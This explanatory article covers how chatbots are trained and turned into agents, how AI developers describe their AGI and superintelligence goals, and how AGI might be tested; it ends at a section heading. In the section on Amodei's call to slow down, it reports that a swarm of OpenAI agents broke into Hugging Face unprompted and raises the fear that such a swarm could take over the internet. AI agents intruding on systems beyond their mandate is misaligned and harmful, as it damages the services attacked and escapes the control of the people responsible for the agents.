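# How far today's chatbots are from AI that outperforms people at any mental task

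## What a chatbot is made of

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and its main rivals are Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Each is built around a large language model, a neural network (a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable settings) that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Some of these companies say they are working towards much more capable AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every mental field. People disagree sharply about how close today's chatbots are to either, partly because they use the word "chatbot" loosely.

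In everyday speech, "ChatGPT" refers to four things. The first is a trained model, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and the rules for calculating with them. The second is the training that set those numbers, which happens in several stages with different aims. The third is the product, an app with accounts, prices and limits. The fourth is the tools and memory connected to the model, such as a browser, access to someone's email, or saved notes about the user.

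The same chatbot can run on different models. ChatGPT launched on a model from the GPT-3.5 series (OpenAI, 2022), and by July 2026 it offered the GPT-5.6 models, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). Copilot picks a model for each request, and users can also choose an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves, according to the Italian news report *Copilot diventa il centro del lavoro* (2026). To attribute a Copilot error to a model, one has to know which model handled the request.

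### Predicting the next piece of text

The first training stage is pretraining. The model receives very large amounts of text and, at every point in it, has to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose, to keep it small, that there are only three candidates to follow "She paid the electricity":

| Next word | Probability the model gives it | Loss if this word comes next |
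|---|---|---|
| bill | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| company | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| bear | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next. If the text continues with "bill", the loss is −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. If it continues with "company", the loss is 1.39. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident miss costs a great deal. For a passage of N tokens, developers take the average:

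L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all the tokens before it)

An algorithm then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower L, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. After one shift, the model might give "bill" a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.70, for a loss of 0.34. Pretraining repeats this an enormous number of times. To write text, the program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chatbots produce all their text this way, however elaborate the product around the model.

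Predicting a page of accounts well takes some arithmetic, and predicting an encyclopedia well takes facts, so a good predictor learns a good deal besides grammar. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were models of this kind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. The paper tested GPT-3 on tasks presented as text, often preceded by a few solved examples, without changing its parameters. On some tasks it did nearly as well as systems given extra training for that one task, but it struggled on others.

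Suppose a person asks any of these systems to "find the error in this budget and email the corrected version", then pastes four lines (rent 1,200, food 450, transport 180, insurance 95) and a total of 1,895. The lines add up to 1,925. A model with only pretraining continues the text as if it were the opening of a document. It is likely to add another sentence to the same office email, such as "and please copy in Maria". It might also produce an answer, particularly if the person writes the prompt as a series of solved examples, but its training doesn't favour an answer over any other plausible continuation.

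### From continuing a text to answering a person

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". To address this, they used a three-step method at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT.

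The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, across some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The standard formula turns the difference between two reward scores into a probability. For example, if answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without a person having to judge each one.

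The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. In tasks where answers should use only information from the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

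The contractors' work mainly made the model easier to use, since a person could now ask for something in plain words and get it. The result doesn't show that the small model had overtaken the large one in ability. The judges were mostly the people whose taste the training had copied, though a group of fresh judges agreed with them at about the same rate. The new training also slightly lowered scores on several public language tests.

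ChatGPT came out of the same method applied to dialogue. Trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Its launch post shows the two models on one trick question, about Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT went along with the premise and described how excited he was to visit. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. (OpenAI chose the example, of course.)

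OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and seems to have expected little of it. Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted a press account that some employees had bet on how many users it would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president wrote that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

Given the budget, a chat model of this generation responds that the total looks wrong, supplies a new one and adds a polite draft of the email. But it may well produce the new total in one go, as the most likely token after "the correct total is", and the sentence reads just as smoothly if that token is wrong. OpenAI listed this weakness at launch and said one cause was that reinforcement learning at that point had "no source of truth". The reward model predicts what people like without checking the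 sum.

### Training on answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the result quickly and automatically. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known answer, for example, or run tests on a piece of code. These are called verifiable tasks, and reinforcement learning on them produced the next kind of system, the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

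OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes reinforcement learning on the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes before its answer. During training, the model learned to break hard steps into easier ones, catch its mistakes, and drop an approach that was failing. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, the earlier chat model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. o1's score rose to 83% when the testers took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

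Those are the developer's own figures for a model it has since deprecated. The differences between them still matter for interpreting any later score, because all three come from the same model using different amounts of computing at answer time. The gains also varied by task. Human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but did not prefer it for some ordinary writing tasks, where no program can mark the answer.

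OpenAI kept o1's raw working hidden and published no full recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. Its researchers first trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a pretrained one, without human-written examples of reasoning. The rewards, as described in a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), came from simple rules that checked whether the answer matched, the code ran and the working was in the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but Guo and colleagues reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its text was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese.

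To train the finished model, R1, the developers alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. They started with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards. Next they had the model produce many candidate answers, kept the best, added material unrelated to reasoning, and trained on the combined set, which the survey puts at around 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of request and reintroduced human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1's training therefore still includes both InstructGPT methods, imitation and preference training.

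With the budget, a reasoning model adds up the lines one at a time, gets 1,925, and finds that this is 30 more than the stated total of 1,895. It can then check its own addition, but it can't tell from the pasted text which number is wrong. The total may be wrong, or somebody may have typed 450 for food when the receipts come to 420, which would make the total correct. The model can point this out and write a good email, but it can't send it.

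### Acting, observing and acting again

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. The mechanism is simpler than the word suggests. The surrounding software puts a list of available tools into the model's input. When the model writes a command in the right format, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model predicts again from there. For the budget the loop could run like this:

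1. The model writes a command to open the spreadsheet, and the software returns its contents.
2. It writes a command to add the four lines. The result, 1,925, does not match the total.
3. It searches the user's files for receipts, and finds that food came to 420.
4. It corrects the food line, reopens the file and sees that everything now adds up to 1,895.
5. It drafts the email and attaches the file. The software stops and asks the user for approval, then sends it.

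The agent differs most from a reasoning model in a chat window at the third step, where it can look up a fact that nobody gave it. That fact changes the answer. If the agent had "corrected" the total, as the chat model did, it would have emailed a wrong budget. The request also never says who should get the email. In 2022 OpenAI admitted that its models usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant. Google says in *Put Gemini to work for you*, its November 2026 announcement of the feature, that its current agent asks a clarifying question.

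Memory is also part of the software around the model. The product saves notes and feeds them back into the model as text, without changing the model itself. This makes a saved fact much easier to delete than one stored in the model's parameters. Claude's users can see what it has saved about them, sorted by topic, and can edit or delete any of it in a settings menu, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*.

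### What the main products include in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, all four big products had put a chatbot and an agent under one name. In ChatGPT, people can use the ordinary chat, which now also handles voice and images, or switch to Work, an agent that operates apps, files and a browser. Since October it has been able to read and send iCloud mail, MacRumors reported, so it can handle the budget request. In September OpenAI added "dots", always-on assistants with their own computer in the cloud, and on 2 December it extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot can take on a standing job, such as watching for a cheaper internet contract.

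In September, Anthropic merged Claude's chat with Cowork, its agent for computer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promises that the user keeps "the final say". Microsoft did something similar with Copilot in November and showed an agent, Autopilot, that it says can follow up emails and move a project along without a prompt. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026) adds that the teams who use it will have to test such claims.

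Gemini's home screen has a switch between Chat and Task. In Task mode, the agent works on a separate virtual computer and can phone a garage to make an appointment or fill a shopping basket, though it asks for approval before buying. Google concedes that some tasks fail, and that on certain websites the agent does most of the task but returns control to the user for the last click. The amount of reasoning is now adjustable too. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the model behind the free agent, has four "thinking levels", according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Google also sells access to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Neon, by subscription.

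A "current chatbot" is a reasoning model that people can talk to, with a memory and with tools that let it work as an agent. Not all users have all of these features. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and a little over 100 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every twelve users, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. OpenAI would not tell Engadget when free accounts might get Dots, its personal agents, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Google opened its free agent to more than 190 countries and territories in December but left out the EU, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), so anyone in Paris who judges Gemini by a free account is judging only the chat.

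## What AI developers say they are building

Most of the companies behind today's chatbots describe them as a step toward more capable AI. They have done so in charters, blog posts, interviews, at least one contract and, since October 2026, a stock-market filing. The source matters. A chief executive who blogs that his company will build superintelligence can change his mind next week with few consequences. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, and investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it. A charter falls in between, since the company presents it as standing policy but can rewrite it.

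### OpenAI's definition, and what became of it

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

That definition is more precise than most of the later ones, but it still leaves a lot open. "Highly autonomous" excludes a program that only replies when somebody types. "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones. "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to their share of economic value. If an economy has 100 kinds of task and 20 of them earn 60% of all wages, a system that outperforms humans at only those 20 would meet the definition by value but not by number. "Economically valuable" excludes unpaid mental work, such as calming a quarrel between one's children, but includes bricklaying,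 which is mostly physical.

OpenAI also made a promise that depended on this definition. It worried that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety, so it said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Outsiders could at least argue about whether a project met that condition, but the promise would have been hard to enforce, because OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and didn't say who would estimate the chance.

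In its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI used a looser phrase, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which no longer mentioned work or autonomy. OpenAI wanted to release successively stronger systems, partly to gain experience of running them and partly to give the public and governments time to adjust, because it thought AGI should arrive gradually rather than suddenly. By that reasoning, ChatGPT is a way to prepare for AGI. OpenAI also acknowledged that its progress "could hit a wall".

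In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". "We love our current products," he added, "but we are here for the glorious future." Soares and Yudkowsky quote this passage in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* Altman did not specify what would count as AGI or superintelligence.

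Altman (2026) returned to AGI in *Our principles*, dated 26 April, but wrote less about it. The text keeps the 2018 mission sentence but drops the definition of AGI it contained. Altman says the goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ...", and mentions superintelligence only as something a few companies might come to control. The rest concerns democracy, prosperity, data centres and how society can withstand new risks. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI was answering criticism it already faces, whereas the Charter dealt mainly with the safety of a future AGI.

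The promise to stop competing and help a rival is also missing. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't mention the Charter, so he hasn't explicitly cancelled the old promise. He commits to being transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, but doesn't explain this change.

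Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want." This June sentence is about what people let the systems do, so it needn't contradict the Charter, which was about what the systems can do. Newspapers could choose to keep their editors even if a system outperformed every one of them at editing. But the Charter is a better guide than the 2026 plan to how capable OpenAI means its systems to be.

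### Anthropic's "powerful AI", in an essay and in a prospectus

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay, he described a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, and he thought it might come as early as 2026. He calls many such systems working together a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase he repeated in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz. This is a much higher standard than OpenAI's because the AI must outperform the best living specialists. When Aguirre collected the main developers' aims in *Who's Involved?*, he noted that Amodei had predicted powerful AI without explicitly saying that he wanted to build it.

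Anthropic goes further in its prospectus (Form S-1). In a draft seen by Reuters in September 2026, it told investors that powerful AI "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*. Such a system would also control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human help. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October. Vesti.bg's *Anthropic вижда огромни ползи от AI, но и рискове* paraphrases the description in much milder terms, as systems that match or exceed leading experts in many disciplines. Because this is a Bulgarian paraphrase, it is weak evidence that Anthropic toned down its description between drafts.

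In its filing, Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. It uses the term 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), but also tells investors: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose." A shareholder might have a case if Anthropic had misdescribed its technology or its plans, but would have little basis for one merely because powerful AI never arrived.

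Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its leaders to weigh humanity's interests against those of investors but doesn't force them to put the company's purpose above everything else. Its seven founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

Reporters focused most on the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing, which lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, though an expert on share offerings told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). SpaceX, which went public in June, used only 38 pages (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*),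 so Anthropic's list is long even for an IPO filing. But companies name every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is a poor measure of what their managers expect.

Anthropic's business plan, set out in its filing for a share offering, is better evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger thezvi read the public text closely and concluded that the core of the plan is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. He also reads it as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that they are paying for future AI systems, not the current Claude. OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed for its own share offering in June, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential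 IPO*.

### What the other developers have said

The record for the rest of the industry is patchier, and much of it consists of single remarks. In the table, the wording for Google DeepMind, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, DeepSeek and Alibaba comes from Aguirre's collection, which dates from about early 2025, and Meta's comes from Soares and Yudkowsky. Microsoft's entry is different because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was using the definition of AGI in his company's contract with OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*. Leaked internal documents show that the contract defines AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

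| Company | Wording | Date and kind of text | People to beat | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | 2018, charter | Humans, level not given | Most work of economic value |
| OpenAI | "generally smarter than humans" | 2023, company post | Humans, level not given | Not listed |
| OpenAI | "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" | January 2025, Altman's post | Not given | Not given |
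| OpenAI | "truly general AI" | April 2026, principles | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" | 2024, Amodei's essay | Nobel laureates | Most relevant fields |
| Anthropic | "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" | September 2026, draft prospectus | Top experts | Nearly all mental fields |
| Google DeepMind | "general AI, or sometimes called AGI" | By early 2025, Demis Hassabis on the terms of Google's purchase | Not given | Not given |
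| Meta | "full general intelligence" | By 2025, Mark Zuckerberg's remarks | Not given | Not given |
| xAI | "a good AGI" | By early 2025, statement of purpose | Not given | Not given, but the purpose is to understand the universe |
| Microsoft | AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" | By early 2026, Nadella on a contract | None | None, only a profit figure |
| Safe Superintelligence | "a safe superintelligence" | By early 2025, company statement | Not given | Not given |
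| DeepSeek | "explore the essence of AGI" | By early 2025, its chief executive | Not given | Not given |
| Alibaba | "closer to achieving AGI" | By early 2025, company statement | Not given | Not given |

Nobody in the table promises AI that outperforms people at any mental task. Anthropic's draft prospectus comes closest, but "nearly all" allows exceptions, and a domain includes many tasks. A system could outperform top lawyers in law overall and still be worse than them at judging whether a nervous witness will cope with testifying. If a statement mentions neither people nor tasks, its meaning depends on how the speaker defines AGI, and researchers have proposed several testable definitions.

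The Microsoft contract's definition has little to do with ability. A company could in principle reach $100 billion in profits by selling a useful chatbot to enough people, even if the chatbot didn't outperform an expert at anything. Nadella doubted that anyone would meet the contract's definition soon, and dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking". We can learn little from these remarks about what Microsoft itself wants to build.

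### Whether chatbots are a "pit stop"

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have long worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, write that AI companies are setting out to make superintelligences and that "chatbots are a pit stop along the way". They cite statements by industry leaders and the enormous sums the companies spend on data centres and researchers. As far as they can tell, a breakthrough could come tomorrow or take another decade.

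Altman and Zuckerberg state an aim, while the passages from Amodei and Hassabis are forecasts. Zuckerberg reversed the usual order of product and research by calling the business opportunities he had been describing "downstream of delivering general intelligence". Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave AGI perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years, but a person can expect something without trying to bring it about. When an interviewer asked whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion, he replied, "No, not an uncontrolled one". Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a developer with this aim, and it pursues it without offering a chatbot. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, announced "one goal and one product", and that product was superintelligence.

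Critics reply that developers talk about this goal to sell something. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called AGI marketing "hypnosis", and some of the timing supports his view. OpenAI published its plan for a personal AGI alongside the news that it had filed to sell shares, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared its own share sale. Companies also use a prospectus to attract investors, despite the legal risks it carries.

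This marketing objection does not settle what the companies want, because someone can profit from a goal and also mean it. Karpf himself is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. *The Gospel According to Anthropic*, in The Nation, makes almost the opposite complaint to Benioff's. It reads the prospectus as the creed of people who believe far too much about their own product, and quotes the prospectus's claim that "intelligence is something humans can build". The marketing objection does give readers reason to doubt that the companies' ambitions show how close the goal is, since a company that needs investors has a reason to describe it as close whether it is or not.

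Some AI executives have criticised the term AGI itself. In August 2025 Altman called it "not a super useful term", Dario Amodei has said he has "always disliked" it, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has called it "outdated". Gizmodo's article treats this as a retreat. Some in the industry say they have outgrown the term and now aim higher, but the article offers a simpler explanation, that large language models can't reach AGI and the companies have begun to notice. Whether the models can reach it is a technical question that the executives' views on the term don't settle.

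The retreat from the word "AGI" is also less clear as evidence about developers' aims. Dario Amodei never liked the word, and the term he uses instead describes something harder to build than the AGI in OpenAI's Charter. A company that was quietly giving up would more likely lower its target. OpenAI was using the word again within a year of Altman's remark, in the phrase "a personal AGI" for everyone, which sounds more like a subscription product than a scientific milestone.

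That use of the word also suits a reading in which OpenAI's products now determine its priorities. Altman and Pachocki divide the company's history into phases. They say that in the second "we became a product company", and that in the third, which has begun, the bigger task is turning capability into tools that people can use. This focus on products fits the agents and assistants that OpenAI spent the autumn selling, but it fits less well with the first goal on the same list, the automated AI researcher, which ordinary subscribers have no obvious use for.

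More statements from the companies won't settle which reading is right, because all of the readings predict that companies will keep talking about the future. Their choices might, when products and the larger goal compete for the same resources, such as chips. A company short of chips can use them to serve more paying users or to train a stronger model, and regular figures on that split would show which it puts first. If products are a pit stop on the way to the larger goal, companies should give up sales to keep research going. If products come first, research should shift towards making existing models cheaper and more reliable. A company that uses the goal only for marketing should lose interest in it once investors have paid. These signs would be hard to interpret, because cheaper models also help research and stronger models also attract customers.

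Anthropic has disclosed that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This figure is relevant to how Anthropic balances caution against capability, but it covers a single week that the company chose. It also doesn't show how much computing power went to improving today's Claude and how much to developing its successors.

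Private documents are also useful because a company has fewer people to impress in them. The few that have become public give mixed evidence. The leaked profit threshold supports the commercial reading, although two companies that share revenue need some number to write into a contract. Anthropic's prospectus already described powerful AI while the document was still confidential, but Anthropic was writing it for investors.

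### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of one of the two leading developers, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet.

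Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and left the other two to be coordinated among companies and governments. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause that people called for in 2023 would have been pointless then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

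The other leaders replied quickly and briefly. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His position had not changed much, since his June plan had already called for an international body that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed". Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not count either reply as an endorsement of the full plan.

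Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, public chatbots would become a poorer guide to what the developers have built.

Hassabis also supported the proposal, but the two governments it most depends on did not, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development of AI. Karpf objected that the leader of a company that was winning the race shouldn't set the pace.

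In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and some control over the overall pace of development, along with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

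All of this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's prospectus. In September, Amodei wrote that the industry must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". In October, on thezvi's reading, Anthropic presented it to investors as essential to its business. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to automate its research up to a legal limit that also binds its rivals, but no such limit exists yet. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example along the way, which makes everyone else race too. He adds that the evaluators have received less than the full access Amodei promised.

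Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion. That day Amodei pledged that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic commits to letting in the evaluators whatever other companies do, but to pacing itself only if the whole industry does. Amodei's pledge sounds like it goes further, promising that Anthropic will act alone if need be. But he named no threshold at which the company would hold a model back, so outsiders have less to hold him to than they had with OpenAI's two-year clause.

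## Turning the goal into a test

One task that people can do and an AI can't is enough to refute the claim that it "outperforms humans at any mental task", but no list of successes can prove the claim, because no list covers every task. Researchers who want a usable test therefore replace "any" with a sample of tasks and a pass mark. They also have to decide which people to compare the system with, how often it must succeed, how much it may cost and how much help it may have. Two people who make these choices differently can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

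### Five things to settle first

A test could compare AI with a typical adult, a working professional, the best living expert or a whole team. The typical adult is the right comparison for judging whether a machine has the sort of intelligence ordinary people have, since even very clever people are bad at most specialist tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An employer thinking of replacing an accountant needs a comparison with accountants. Judging whether AI could cure a disease that no specialist has been able to cure requires a comparison with the best experts or whole research teams.

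The choice of comparison group can change how the same piece of work is rated. Suppose 10 of 100 adults can read Portuguese, and a system translates a Portuguese letter better than three of those ten. It has outperformed 93% of all the adults, because the other 90 can't translate the letter at all, but only 30% of those who can read Portuguese.

Choosing the tasks is harder. Tests based on paid work can use wages to measure how important each task is, and they cover the work that workers and governments worry about. Tests of separate abilities, such as memory or spatial reasoning, are better at showing where a system is weak, but a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that the models that scored higher on abstract puzzles were not necessarily the ones whose answers people preferred.

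Reliability is easy to forget because a demonstration shows only one attempt. If a system solves a task in half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten. Counting the best attempt is fair for mathematical proofs, where a checker can discard the failures. Payroll has to be right every time, so the test should count how often the system succeeds in every attempt. The average success rate shows how likely a single request is to succeed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a complex task.

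A test that ignores cost shows whether AI can do a task at all, and there is a good argument for starting with one, because costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops to a quarter or less each year. At that rate, a $1 billion workload would cost about $250,000 after six years. But a system that needs $1 billion to do an accountant's job won't replace accountants this year. Time matters too. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

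A tester also has to decide whether to examine the model alone or with its browser, code editor and saved notes. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures searching instead of memory. At a minimum, they want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools.

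### Levels of depth and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose "levels of AGI" in *Position*. The levels grade a system on performance (depth), which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Above the lowest AI level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so the translator in the Portuguese example would be at the 30th percentile, not the 93rd.

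| Level | Performance | Example with a narrow task | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | No comparison | Calculator | Online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
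| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, for chess | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, for protein structures | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The last column is out of date, but it shows how the grading works. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code. Morris and colleagues still rated them Emerging overall, because they were only at that level on most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

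Morris and colleagues base the levels on what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking to qualify. They leave out physical tasks but include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system qualifies if it could do the work, even if nobody uses it, since laws and public distrust can keep a capable system from being used. They also want tests to use tasks that people value in real life, even when those are hard to score.

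Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's Charter to Exceptional AGI, the 99th-percentile level on this scale. The Charter doesn't specify which "humans" it means, and this is a strict reading. If it means typical workers, Competent would be a closer match.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no test. They leave open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks should be compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. Because no list of tasks can be complete, they want testers to keep adding new ones.

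### Ten domains and a percentage

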